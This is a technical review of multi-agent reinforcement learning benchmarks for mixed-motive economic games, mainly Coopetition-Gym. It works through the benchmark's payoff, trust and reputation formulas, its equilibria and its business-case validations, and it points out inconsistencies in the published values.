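# Benchmarking multi-agent reinforcement learning in mixed-motive economic games with trust and reciprocity

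## What is compared, and in which games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and what each earns depends on what the others do. Researchers compare algorithms for this on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In most of these tasks, the agents either work as one team or compete against each other. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier both profit from a better product, but they bargain over the margin. Management scholars call such relationships coopetition. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) turned their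 mathematical account of coopetition into a benchmark of twenty games.

### A joint project for two

Suppose two firms run a project together. In each round, each firm has 10 units of money and can put any part of it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and the firms split it equally. Each unit contributed returns 0.75 to the firm that gave it and 0.75 to its partner, so a firm always earns more in that round by keeping its money. Yet each firm ends the round with 15 if both contribute everything, compared with 10 if both keep everything. If one firm contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 7.5 and its partner with 17.5.

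A player's payoff is the amount it receives under the rules at each step. An episode is one play of the game from beginning to end. Here, each round is followed by another with probability 0.99, so an episode lasts 100 rounds on average. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action based on what it observes. Two examples are "keep everything" and "contribute everything at first, then match the partner's last contribution".

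The reward is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase. It can differ from the payoff because a researcher can add a share of the partner's payoff to it or give every agent the group's average payoff. A return is the sum of either payoffs or rewards over one episode, and the two sums can differ considerably. A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one game with one random seed, the number that determines the random events in training.

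Three simple policies for the joint project give these average returns, counted in the player's own payoffs:

| Own policy | Partner always contributes | Partner matches | Partner always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 1,500 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Match | 1,500 | 1,500 | 997.5 |
| Always keep | 1,750 | 1,007.5 | 1,000 |

Benchmark studies commonly use self-play, in which copies of one algorithm fill every seat in both training and scoring. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal of the table, where the contributor and the matcher tie at 1,500 and the keeper comes last with 1,000. When a contributor plays a keeper, however, the keeper scores 1,750 and the contributor 750, so their order reverses even though the rules and policies are the same. The contributor and the matcher also no longer tie when each is paired with a keeper.

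### The general form, and the moving target

The joint project is a small general-sum stochastic game, or Markov game. Such a game has n players, a set S of states and, for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the players in state s take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A function πᵢ(s, a) gives player i's payoff. (Pant and Yu use π for payoffs, though most reinforcement learning papers use it for policies.) In the joint project, the state can be the pair of contributions from the previous round.

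Write σᵢ for player i's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions given what it observes. Its expected return in payoffs is then

Jᵢ(σ₁, …, σₙ) = E[ Σₜ πᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and this depends on everybody's policy. "General-sum" means that the payoff functions need not stand in any fixed relation. If they are all identical, the game is purely cooperative; if two players' payoffs always add up to zero, it is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can raise its own Jᵢ by changing its policy alone.

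An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards only, and treats the other players as part of the environment. With σ₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i, the environment that it faces when it can see the state has the transition rule

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. The standard theory of learning for a single agent takes Pᵢ as fixed. Here σ₋ᵢ sits inside it, and σ₋ᵢ changes whenever the partners learn. In the joint project, steady contribution earns 1,500 against a matcher and steady keeping only 1,007.5. If the partner's own learning then carries it towards keeping everything, contribution earns 750 and keeping 1,000. The experience that the first agent gathered earlier describes a partner who no longer exists.

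Centralised training is meant to ease this problem. During training, the algorithm uses all agents' information, typically in a critic, which estimates an agent's expected future return. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. A critic whose inputs include the partners' behaviour can attribute a drop in return to that behaviour, whereas an independent learner observes only that the same action now earns a lower return. But the partners still keep learning, and the critic has more information to process. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a centralised algorithm of this kind, MAPPO, on nine mixed-motive games. MAPPO did well in two games but fell behind independent learners that shared a common reward in two others. It was also less stable in training.

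### Why a score means less here

The overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* defines a task as cooperative if all agents receive the same reward at every step, and as competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss. Scores are fairly easy to interpret in both cases. In a cooperative task, every agent has the same return, so a higher return is better for all of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same value, so a researcher can judge a policy by how much it could lose against the best possible opponent.

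Neither yardstick works for the joint project, because it has more than one equilibrium. Two matchers are in equilibrium and earn 1,500 each. Two keepers are also in equilibrium and earn 1,000 each, since a firm that starts contributing to a keeper only loses by it. Matching is an equilibrium only because the ending is uncertain. If the firms knew which round was last, neither would have a reason to contribute in it, so neither would have a reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the start. An algorithm whose runs end half the time in each equilibrium has a mean score of 1,250, which none of its runs produced. The *Environment Reference*, Coopetition-Gym's software documentation, also lists two equilibria for games with trust, a cooperative one at high trust and a defecting one at low trust.

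The other problem is that a firm earns the highest return in the table, 1,750, by exploiting its partner. The two firms together earn 2,500 in that pairing, against 3,000 when both contribute. Ranking agents by their own return puts the exploiter first, while ranking them by the group's total cannot distinguish a matcher from a contributor that anyone can exploit if each plays only against copies of itself. No theorem determines whether the score should measure individual return or the group's total, so the benchmarker has to choose.

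Guo and colleagues concluded that return alone does not capture behaviour, so they added a separate count for each of their games, such as the number of river tiles agents clean or the number of apples they leave unpicked. These counts can also mislead. In the apple-harvesting games, agents with a strongly altruistic reward sometimes left apples for others, but nobody picked them, so the number of unpicked apples rose while the collective return fell.

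### Pixel worlds and closed-form games

Suites of mixed-motive games differ mostly in how much of the world they simulate. The older work started from the observation that real cooperation is rarely a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) puts agents into small two-dimensional worlds where cooperating or defecting is a property of a whole policy. In one of its games, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward that grows with the number of wolves within that radius.

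In such a world, the researcher has to work out what the dilemma is. Let C(k) and D(k) be the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when k of the other players cooperate. Guo and colleagues adopt conditions from this literature under which an N-player game is a social dilemma if C(N−1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and if at least one of two temptations, fear or greed, is present. Both mean that D(k) > C(k), fear when few others cooperate and greed when many do. The joint project has both temptations, because a defector gets 10 and a cooperator 7.5 when the partner keeps, and a defector gets 17.5 and a cooperator 15 when the partner contributes.

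To check their own games, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and defectors from agents trained on individual rewards, mixed them in varying numbers, and averaged the payoffs over 30 episodes. They found fear in six games and greed mainly in the other three. The check is worth making because the name of such a game does not determine which dilemma the agents face. For example, Pant and Yu describe Wolfpack as a temporal version of the stag hunt, a dilemma of fear without greed, but Leibo and colleagues measured its payoffs and found the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as well as the stag hunt.

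Leibo and colleagues presented Melting Pot, the broadest of the suites, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Its games have two to sixteen players, though most have around eight, and its tests place trained agents among partners they have never met. The second version has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), a software framework for training agents on it. Training takes a lot of computation because agents have to learn to interpret images before they can learn to cooperate. Guo and colleagues say it requires either more than 1,000 processors or a very long time.

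SocialJax rebuilds games from the second version of Melting Pot as grids of numbers and runs them on a graphics processor. Each agent sees an 11-by-11 window of the grid. A billion steps of the two-player game Coins take under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training library. All of the gain comes from running many copies in parallel. A single copy of Coins runs at about 2,000 steps a second, slower than the original's 12,000, but 4,096 copies together reach 3.4 million. The added speed mainly lets researchers run each algorithm more times. However, SocialJax has only nine games to Melting Pot's fifty, and it does not test learning from images.

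Coopetition-Gym has no spatial world. At each step, an agent chooses how much to contribute, from zero up to its endowment, and formulas turn the contributions into payoffs. The contribution directly measures how much an agent cooperates, so researchers don't have to infer cooperation from a series of moves. They can also derive the games' equilibria on paper or compute them numerically. For the two-player trust dilemma, for instance, the documentation gives an equilibrium contribution of about 35 out of 100 for a single round and a joint optimum of 100, so researchers can interpret a learned contribution of 60 without results from other algorithms.

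The suite leaves out vision, movement and any separate act of competition. An agent can hold back its contribution, but it cannot undercut a price or sabotage a rival. Pant and Yu compare their suite with five other suites or lines of work on four properties: continuous actions, adjustable sharing of payoffs in the reward, computed reference policies, and games calibrated to real cases. Only Coopetition-Gym has all four, but it was designed to have them. Including unfamiliar partners or learning from images in the comparison would have favoured Melting Pot.

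### Do simple dilemmas say anything about deployed agents?

Good conduct in any of these games is weak evidence of good conduct in a real setting such as a supply chain. The agents that companies now use are mostly language models that negotiate in words, and their behaviour can shift with the wording of a task. Their training data very likely included material on the prisoner's dilemma, and they may detect that they are being tested. Apparent cooperation may also be incompetence. A policy that picks its contribution at random gives away half its endowment on average, which looks moderately generous.

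Part of this worry does not apply to the algorithms compared here. A small network that starts from random weights and receives only a list of numbers has not been trained on any text and has no wording to react to. The worry about incompetence does apply, and it is a reason to include a random policy among the baselines. The remaining question is whether the results transfer. Pant and Yu acknowledge that their games are more stylised than those with a simulated world, but defend this as necessary for control. A researcher who knows a game's solution and can hold its rules fixed can change the reward alone and see whether the ranking of algorithms changes. They also calibrated four of the games to documented business relationships, such as the Samsung–Sony joint venture in display panels, and each reproduced more than 80% of the points on a checklist drawn from the historical record. They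 describe these four as existence proofs, not a representative sample.

The defence supports the modest claim that one algorithm copes better than another under particular conditions, such as when trust breaks quickly and recovers slowly. It does not support forecasts about deployed agents. Failures probably generalise somewhat better than successes, because if an algorithm cannot sustain cooperation with one partner in a fully observable game, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a game where it can observe less.

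### The Coopetition-Gym study

Pant and Yu used the suite to compare sixteen learning algorithms, seven of them independent learners and nine with centralised training, on twenty games. The games fall into four classes and have two to six agents and 40 to 200 steps per episode. In each run, all the agents used the same algorithm. Every algorithm was trained under three reward settings: private (own payoff), integrated (own payoff plus partners' weighted payoffs) and cooperative (the group average). The basic design used seven random seeds, which gives 6,720 combinations, minus a few because one algorithm is unsuited to two-player games. The whole study, including side experiments, cost about $10,500 in rented computing.

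The numbers in brackets are agents and steps.

| Class | Games |
|---|---|
| Interdependence | Partner hold-up (2, 100); platform ecosystem (5, 100); dynamic partner selection (4, 100); synergy search (2, 100); Renault–Nissan (2, 60) |
| Trust | Trust dilemma (2, 100); recovery race (2, 150); Samsung–Sony (2, 40); cooperative negotiation (2, 100); reputation market (2 or 5, 100) |
| Collective action | Team production (4, 100); loyalty team (4, 100); coalition formation (6, 150); Apache project (5 or 6, 60); public goods (4, 100) |
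| Reciprocity | Reciprocal dilemma (2, 100); gift exchange (2, 100); indirect reciprocity (4, 150); graduated sanction (6, 200); Apple App Store (3, 66) |

Two entries in the table above list two agent counts because Pant and Yu give both. They give the reputation market two agents in their first overview of the games and five in the detailed descriptions. Five is more likely, because they count nine two-player games in their software check, and the table already has nine without the reputation market. The Apache game, which models the volunteers behind the Apache web server, has five agents in both overviews but six wherever they discuss its failed runs.

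The software's default settings can also mislead anyone who repeats the study, because they differ from the settings in the table. By default, the Samsung–Sony and Renault–Nissan games run for 100 steps, and dynamic partner selection has six agents and runs for 50 steps. The documentation lists between 8 and 40 agents for the Apache game.

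## Setting the rules for interdependence and trust

In the joint project, a firm always earned more in the current round by keeping its money. The payoffs in Coopetition-Gym are gentler, because part of each contribution creates value that the contributor alone receives. For a contribution of a units, this individual value is

f(a) = 20 ln(1 + a).

The logarithm makes returns diminish. The first unit is worth 13.9, the twentieth about 1 and the hundredth 0.2. Each unit costs 1, so a player with no partner would contribute 19 units.

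Partners matter through a synergy term. Pant and Yu use the geometric mean of all contributions, g = (a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)^(1/n), and give it a weight γ of 0.65. In an earlier report, Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, combined the two terms into a player's payoff:

πᵢ = eᵢ − aᵢ + f(aᵢ) + αᵢ · γ · g

Here eᵢ is the player's endowment and αᵢ is its share of the synergy. The shares add up to 1, and the players agree on them before the game starts, as firms do in a contract.

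One zero makes the whole product zero, so a single non-contributor removes the synergy term for everybody. If four players contribute 25 each, the term is 16.25, or about 4 per player with equal shares. If one of them contributes nothing, the other three are left with only their individual value. But the drop is concentrated very close to zero. A contribution of just 1 from the fourth player restores 45% of the term, and in a pair it restores 20%. A complete free-rider also hurts itself most, since it forgoes almost 41 units of individual value, net of cost, that it could have had by contributing 19. Players are therefore tempted to contribute somewhat less than would be best for the group, rather than nothing.

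That temptation is small. For two equal players, each with an endowment of 100, the equilibrium condition is −1 + 20/(1 + a) + 0.65/4 = 0, which gives a contribution of 22.9 and a payoff of 148.0 each. Replacing 0.65/4 with 0.65/2 gives the best joint contribution, which is 28.6, with a payoff of 148.5 each. Pant and Yu write that the weight of 0.65 is high enough for full cooperation to beat the equilibrium by a wide margin, but under the published formulas each player gets only 124.8 if both contribute all 100.

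The reference points mentioned earlier for the trust dilemma, an equilibrium of about 35 and a joint optimum of 100, come from the game's documentation page, Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*. The page uses a different synergy formula, √(a₁a₂) · (1 + 0.70c), where c is the smaller of the two contributions as a fraction of the endowment. With this formula, contributing everything is the joint optimum. So in a single round, a learned contribution of 60 is either too low or far too high, depending on the formula. Anyone who uses these reference points should take the formula from the code tagged v1.0.0, which Pant and Yu identify as the version that produced their data.

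### How much a partner's payoff counts

The interdependence matrix D contains a number between 0 and 1 for each ordered pair of players. The entry Dᵢⱼ measures how strongly player i depends on player j, and i weights j's payoff by this amount. Dᵢⱼ and Dⱼᵢ can differ. In the Samsung–Sony game, Sony's weight on Samsung is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony is 0.64, because Sony needed Samsung's factories more than Samsung needed Sony.

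These weights determine when an agent has a reason to exploit its partner. According to Pant and Yu, an action benefits an agent if the agent's own gain exceeds the partner's loss multiplied by D. Suppose the agent gains 5 and the partner loses 7. For Samsung, the weighted loss is 0.64 × 7 = 4.48, which leaves a net gain of 0.52. For Sony, the weighted loss is 0.86 × 7 = 6.02, which leaves a net loss of 1.02. The action is worthwhile only when D is below the ratio of gain to loss, here 5/7 or about 0.71. The test applies to agents whose training reward includes the partner's weighted payoff. It covers only one step, so it leaves out any later losses from reduced trust.

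To estimate D, an analyst lists a firm's goals and gives each a weight for its importance. The analyst then judges how critical the partner is for each goal, from 0 to 1. A sole supplier gets 1, and one of n equivalent suppliers gets 1/n. D is the weighted average of these criticality values. Pant and Yu worked this out for the Samsung–Sony venture from business case studies and industry reports:

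| Firm | Goal | Weight | Criticality of partner | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Panel manufacturing capacity | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Sony | Production expertise | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 |
| Sony | Other goals | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung | Capital investment | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.320 |
| Samsung | Guaranteed panel purchases | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Samsung | Association with a premium brand | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
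| Samsung | Other goals | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung. These totals are less precise than two decimal places imply, since every weight and criticality value is a judgement. If the analyst had put the criticality of Samsung's manufacturing capacity at 0.7 instead of 1.0, Sony's D would be 0.71, and the exploitative action above would just about be worthwhile for Sony too. Pant and Yu considered a similar change, putting the criticality at 0.5 with a second supplier, which lowers Sony's D to 0.61.

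The published values also vary. Pant and Yu rounded them to 0.8 and 0.6 for their validation runs, which doesn't change the outcome of the temptation test. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Classes* lists the original 0.86 and 0.64, but its *Parameter Reference* lists 0.45 and 0.40 for the same venture. With the values 0.45 and 0.40, both firms gain from exploitation.

Whether dependence should translate into concern for a partner's payoff is debatable. Pant and Yu distinguish D from altruism. In their view, a firm that depends on its partner has a selfish reason to care how the partner does, because it needs the partner to succeed. This is plausible when losses could stop the partner from delivering. But Sony needed Samsung to supply panels, not to make a profit, and a buyer that depends on a supplier still wants a lower price. A high D could just as well describe a firm that its partner can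 exploit.

D also has little effect in the payoff formula, because one player's contribution affects the other's payoff only through the synergy term. If two equal players raise their weights on each other from 0 to 1, their equilibrium contribution rises from 22.9 to 28.6. Without synergy, it would not change. Pant and Yu nevertheless report an experiment with γ = 0 in which investment under the logarithmic value function rose by 52% as D went from 0 to 0.9. Their published payoff formula cannot produce this result, so the experiment must have used a different rule.

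### Trust that falls faster than it rises

In the trust games, each player i has a level of trust Tᵢⱼ in each partner j, from 0 to 1. After every step, the game compares the partner's contribution with a baseline, the level that players expect of each other. It turns the difference into a signal s, which runs from −1 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. Pant and Yu then update trust as follows:

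T′ = T + 0.10 · s · (1 − T) if s is positive

T′ = T − 0.30 · |s| · T if s is negative

One full defection lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Each fully cooperative step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the partner needs 13 such steps to bring trust back to 0.9.

Pant and Yu describe this as a three-to-one negativity bias, in line with psychological research in which bad experiences weigh more than good ones. The loss rate is three times the gain rate, but the rule multiplies the loss rate by the existing trust, T, and the gain rate by the trust still missing, 1 − T. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore 3T/(1 − T), which equals three only when trust is 0.5.

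| Trust before the step | Gain from full cooperation | Loss from full defection | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 27 |

Below 0.25 the bias reverses, and a good step adds more trust than a bad step removes. A partner who fully cooperates half the time and fully defects the other half will keep trust around 0.25. Defecting therefore hurts a learning agent more when trust is high than when it is low. An agent that ruins trust early in training, while it is still exploring, has little to lose by continuing to defect.

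According to Coopetition-Gym, the trust dilemma multiplies payoffs by 1 + κT, where T is trust and κ is a constant. With κ = 1, a fall in trust from 0.9 to 0.63 cuts a player's payoff by about 14%, whereas moving from the equilibrium to the best joint contribution raises the single-round payoff calculated above by 0.3%. Most of the incentive to cooperate therefore comes from trust. The game also ends early if average trust falls below 0.05. Two players who start at 0.5 and defect fully reach that point in seven steps and lose the payoffs from the remaining 93. In the reciprocity games, trust also scales how strongly agents respond to each other's recent behaviour.

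Coopetition-Gym's documentation is also inconsistent about the rates. Its parameter list gives defaults of 0.10 and 0.30 for the trust dilemma, while the game's own page gives 0.15 and 0.45. The ratio is the same, but at the higher rates one defection lowers trust from 0.9 to about 0.5, and recovery takes 10 steps.

### The slower reputation layer

The update above has no memory beyond the current level of trust. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, added a second layer that keeps a record of past violations. They call it reputation damage, R, and it also runs from 0 to 1:

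R′ = R + 0.60 · |s| · (1 − R) − 0.03 · R

The middle term applies only when the signal is negative. One full defection immediately raises damage from 0 to 0.60. The damage then fades by only 3% per step, so it takes 23 steps to halve.

The published versions differ in how this record holds trust back:

- In the 2025 report, Pant and Yu multiply every gain in trust by 1 − R. After one full defection from 0.9, a return to 0.9 then takes 23 cooperative steps instead of 13.
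- The page on the trust dilemma has a hard ceiling, so trust can never exceed 1 − R. With the damage rates above, the same recovery takes 59 steps. The whole Samsung–Sony game lasts only 40.
- In the code shown in Coopetition-Gym's *Trust Dynamics*, a cooperative step moves trust a tenth of the way towards 1 − R. This has an odd side effect. After the defection, trust is 0.63 and the ceiling is 0.40, so the partner's next cooperative step lowers trust by 0.023.
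- In the 2026 paper, the trust equation has no such limit, and Pant and Yu describe reputation as a smoothed average of past trust.

The choice changes how hard some of the games are. The recovery race, for example, starts with trust at 0.25 and damage at 0.50, and the players have 150 steps to reach a trust of 0.90. At the default rates, perfect cooperation reaches that level in 20 steps without a reputation limit and in 53 with a hard ceiling. An algorithm that needs 100 steps to learn to cooperate would have time to finish without the limit but not with the hard ceiling.

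The limit on recovery fades if damage decays by 3% per step, although Coopetition-Gym describes it as permanent. Without further violations, damage of 0.60 falls to about 0.03 over 100 steps. The 2025 report also makes players lose more trust in partners they depend on, by multiplying each loss by 1 + 0.5D. With Sony's D of 0.86, one full defection by Samsung would reduce Sony's trust from 0.9 to 0.51 instead of 0.63.

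### Does the signal see the size of a defection?

All these calculations assume full cooperation or full defection. How often real contributions count as full depends on the formula for the signal:

s = tanh(κ · (a − b))

Here a is the partner's contribution, b is the baseline and κ is normally 1. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat once its input exceeds 2, so the units matter. If contributions ran from 0 to 1, the signal would distinguish small deviations from large ones. In the trust dilemma they run from 0 to 100, so without rescaling, a deviation of 2 gives a signal of 0.96 and a deviation of 50 gives 1.00.

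The published evidence mostly points to no rescaling. The code in Coopetition-Gym's documentation of trust applies tanh to the raw difference, and Pant and Yu note that the signal saturates at a deviation of roughly 1.5 units. But the page on the trust dilemma divides the difference by the baseline and leaves out tanh altogether. With a baseline of 35 and κ = 1, the two rules compare as follows:

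| Partner's contribution | Signal with tanh of the raw difference | Signal with the relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 33 | −0.96 | −0.06 |
| 37 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.86 |

Under the first rule, a partner who falls 2 units short of the baseline damages trust almost as much as one who contributes nothing, and a partner who contributes 37 units builds almost as much trust as one who contributes everything. An agent that learns this will contribute just above the baseline. A researcher might then conclude that the algorithm is bad at learning to cooperate, even though it has learned the rule well.

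Such a rule rewards steadiness more than generosity. Coopetition-Gym reports, from a set of 760 experiments, that a constant policy contributed an average of 55% of the endowment and ended with 98.7% trust. A random policy contributed only slightly less, 47.7%, but ended with 7.1% trust. The equations explain most of the difference in trust. With a baseline of 35, a uniformly random contribution falls below it about a third of the time, which is enough to push reputation damage to nearly 0.9 and keep trust near its minimum. But random play would also do badly under the relative rule, so the comparison does not show which rule the code uses.

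A one-step test would show whether the software uses the raw rule or the relative one. In this test, the trust dilemma starts at a trust of 0.5 and one player contributes 33. The other player's trust, which is in the information that the software returns after each step, should then be about 0.36 under the raw rule and 0.49 under the relative one with the default rates. If the weight for dependence is active, trust will drop somewhat more in both cases, but the two results will still be easy to tell apart.

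### What the four business cases show

Pant and Yu scored the four calibrated games on historical checklists, giving Renault–Nissan 49 of 60 points (81.7%), the Apache web server project 52 of 60 (86.7%), Apple's App Store 48 of 55 (87.3%) and Samsung–Sony 59 of 60 (98.3%). These percentages are shares of checklist points, not shares of the firms' behavior that the model predicted.

Pant and Yu report that two independent analysts coded a sixty-item rubric against historical records. The rubrics come from Pant and Yu's own technical reports, so the people who built the models also decided what would count as a match. For Renault–Nissan, Coopetition-Gym divides the points equally among five phases of the alliance. Four phases scored 10 of 12, and the phase from 2010 to 2018, under Carlos Ghosn, scored 9.

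The Samsung–Sony report describes a more mechanical procedure. Pant and Yu checked, for instance, whether contributions fell between 20 and 60, and whether cooperation rose by 20% to 100% and dropped by 5% to 25% under competitive pressure. Their stricter version penalised any rise above 80%. They scored thousands of simulated trials this way, far more than two analysts could code by hand, so the analysts probably worked on a different stage.

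The 2026 paper reports the Samsung–Sony score inconsistently. One table lists 58/60 as 98.3%, but 58/60 is 96.7%. Elsewhere the paper gives 59/60, which is 98.3%. In a footnote, Pant and Yu attribute the 59 to a one-point refinement of one criterion during peer review and say that the earlier preprint also reported 59/60. However, the December 2025 version of that preprint has 58/60, as does the software documentation. Most likely, the refinement raised the score from 58 to 59, and the table paired the old score with the new percentage. The extra point hardly matters, but it would reflect a change in the criterion rather than an improvement in the model.

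A more serious problem is that Pant and Yu used the same case to choose the parameters and to test them. They tried several values for the factor in the value function (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25) and for the synergy weight, and the combination of 20 and 0.65 scored best. With those values, the model predicts that contributions rise by 41%, from 19.0 to 26.9. This falls within the range they treat as realistic, 15% to 50%, which they take from industry analyses of how joint ventures increase production. A model with this many adjustable numbers can match a handful of outcomes from one venture without capturing why they happened.

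It was also easy to score well on the checklist. An alternative value function, a^0.75, predicted a rise of 166%, more than three times the top of the historical range, and still scored 46 of 60 points, or 77%. Each case has its own checklist, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but this makes the 81.7% for Renault–Nissan look less impressive. The 22,000 simulated trials add little support. Pant and Yu report a very large difference between the two value functions (a Cohen's d of 9.87, where 0.8 counts as large), but this shows only that the logarithm reliably beats the alternative on their checklist when the parameters vary a little. The twelve test cases add no new historical evidence, because one is the Samsung–Sony venture itself and the other eleven are generic configurations, such as a supply chain or a research consortium, with no historical record.

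The validated models also differ from the games that the algorithms played. The Samsung–Sony score in the 2025 report is for a computed equilibrium, while the game has 40 steps with changing trust. The documented Renault–Nissan calibration has 26 yearly steps and a starting trust of 0.30, while the game in the study has 60 steps and its default starting trust in Coopetition-Gym is 0.45. A good score for a validated model therefore supports the corresponding game only indirectly.

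A more convincing test would set all the parameters using one joint venture and then predict the course of another. Analysts would score the predictions without knowing which model produced them. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as a model in which both firms always contribute the same amount. If the baseline scored nearly as well, the trust and synergy equations would have added little.

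## Setting the rules for collective action and reciprocity

Unlike the synergy formula, which multiplies contributions, the team-production game adds them up. The other members can therefore make up for a free-rider, who does little work but takes an equal share. Four members each choose an effort a between 0 and 50. If S is their total effort, the team's output is

Q = 25 · S^0.7

Each member receives a quarter of the output and pays 1 for each unit of its own effort:

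πᵢ = Q/4 − aᵢ

Output rises sub-linearly with total effort because the exponent is below 1, so doubling total effort raises output by only 62%. Pant and Yu mistakenly describe the increase as super-linear.

### The free-riding equilibrium

An extra unit of effort costs a member 1 and earns it a quarter of the extra output. In equilibrium the two are equal:

(25/4) · 0.7 · S^(−0.3) = 1

This gives S^0.3 = 4.375, so S = 4.375^(1/0.3), or about 137. If the members share the work equally, each contributes 34.2 and earns 161 per step.

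The equilibrium condition fixes only total effort, so efforts of 50, 50, 37 and 0 are also an equilibrium. The idle member earns 196 and the two hardest workers earn 146 each, but the average payoff is 161 in both cases. Finding one idle agent and three busy ones therefore doesn't show that training failed to reach an equilibrium.

Extra effort raises the team's combined payoff until total effort reaches about 13,900. The cap limits the total to 200, so the team does best when everyone contributes 50, which earns each member 205. Free-riding reduces the team's payoff by about a fifth from that maximum, a milder loss than in the textbook version. In CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, farmers decide whether to contribute to an irrigation project, and each earns more by not contributing, whatever the others do. They all end up with nothing, although each would have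 received $22 if everyone had contributed. The benchmark's own public goods game is closer to this version, since Coopetition-Gym lists zero contribution as its equilibrium.

The equilibrium depends heavily on team size. With the same constants, three members would all work at the cap, so there would be no dilemma. Five members would contribute 13 each, and six would contribute 5.9 each. It is unclear whether the Apache game has five or six agents. If it uses these constants, a sixth agent would cut each agent's contribution in the free-riding equilibrium by more than half.

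### Conflicting values for the equilibrium

Pant and Yu report an equilibrium effort of 3.53 per member for the same constants. The natural logarithm of 34.2 is 3.53, so they may have printed the logarithm by mistake. Coopetition-Gym's documentation page *TeamProduction-v0* gives an equilibrium effort of 6.8 and a joint optimum of 18.4. That optimum can't be right under the published formula, because members would earn 108 each by contributing 18.4, less than they earn in the free-riding equilibrium.

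The general formula also contains an error. In their report on loyalty, Pant and Yu give each member's effort as (ωβ/nc)^(1/(1−β)), where ω is the productivity factor (here 25), β the exponent (0.7), n the number of members and c the unit cost. This expression is actually the total effort, and their own best-response formula uses it as the total by subtracting the other members' effort from it. If it were each member's effort, each would contribute 137, almost three times the cap. The appendix also gives algebraically identical formulas for the best joint effort and the equilibrium effort, although the text says the joint effort is higher.

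One of Pant and Yu's worked examples, a software team of six who each have a maximum effort of 10, shows how much this can matter. They evaluate 3.5^3.33 as 0.62 and conclude that each member works at about 6% of capacity. The correct value is about 65, or 10.9 per member, so everyone would work at full capacity. They also report that a numerical solver came within 5% of their formula in 96.5% of 625 parameter settings. A correct solver could not match the printed formula this well, so either the code contains a different formula or the solver has the same error.

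These conflicts leave open which effort the Nash reference policy uses. This is the fixed strategy that is supposed to play the free-riding equilibrium, and it serves as the lower yardstick for learners in the collective action games. The choice has a large effect on any claim of "above-Nash" cooperation:

| Effort of the reference policy | Origin of the value | Its payoff per step | Lead of a team at 34.2 | Lead of a team at 50 |
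|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.53 | Benchmark paper | 36 | +344% | +464% |
| 6.8 | Documentation | 56 | +187% | +264% |
| 34.2 | Correct equilibrium | 161 | 0% | +27% |
| 50 | Printed formula, cut to the cap | 205 | −21% | 0% |

With a reference effort of 3.53, a team that free-rides exactly as theory predicts earns more than four times the resulting Nash payoff, so it appears to cooperate. A team that chooses its efforts at random averages about 131 per step, which is also far above that Nash payoff but 19% below the correct equilibrium payoff.

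The table can also be used to check published results. In this game, no team can beat the correct equilibrium by more than 27% in average payoff. A larger lead would mean that the reference policy's effort was too low or that the score included something besides payoffs. A more direct check is to read the equilibrium value that the software returns after each reset. If it is correct, each member's payoffs under the reference policy should total about 16,100 over 100 steps. If the value is 3.53 or 6.8, every "above-Nash" result needs to be recomputed before it is used.

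Even with a correct reference, Pant and Yu read too much into a positive gap when they take it to mean that an algorithm has found a cooperative equilibrium better than the free-riding one. A team whose members contribute 40 each has a positive gap, even though any member would gain in that step by working less. The team might have stopped training before its members learned to free-ride. To show that the cooperation is stable, a researcher would have to retrain one member against the others and see whether it starts to free-ride.

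### What loyalty adds

Loyalty is meant to make cooperation pay. Each member has a loyalty score θ from 0 to 1, which is its average effort over recent steps divided by the cap. Pant and Yu give a memory window of 3 to 10 steps, with a default of 10 in one of the software's helper modules. The member then receives a bonus on top of its payoff:

Lᵢ = θᵢ · (0.8 · m + 0.3 · aᵢ)

The average payoff of a member's teammates is m. The first part of the bonus gives a loyal member a share of this average, and the second refunds part of its own effort. If everyone has contributed 50 for the whole window, the bonus is 0.8 × 205 + 0.3 × 50 = 179, which nearly doubles what each member receives.

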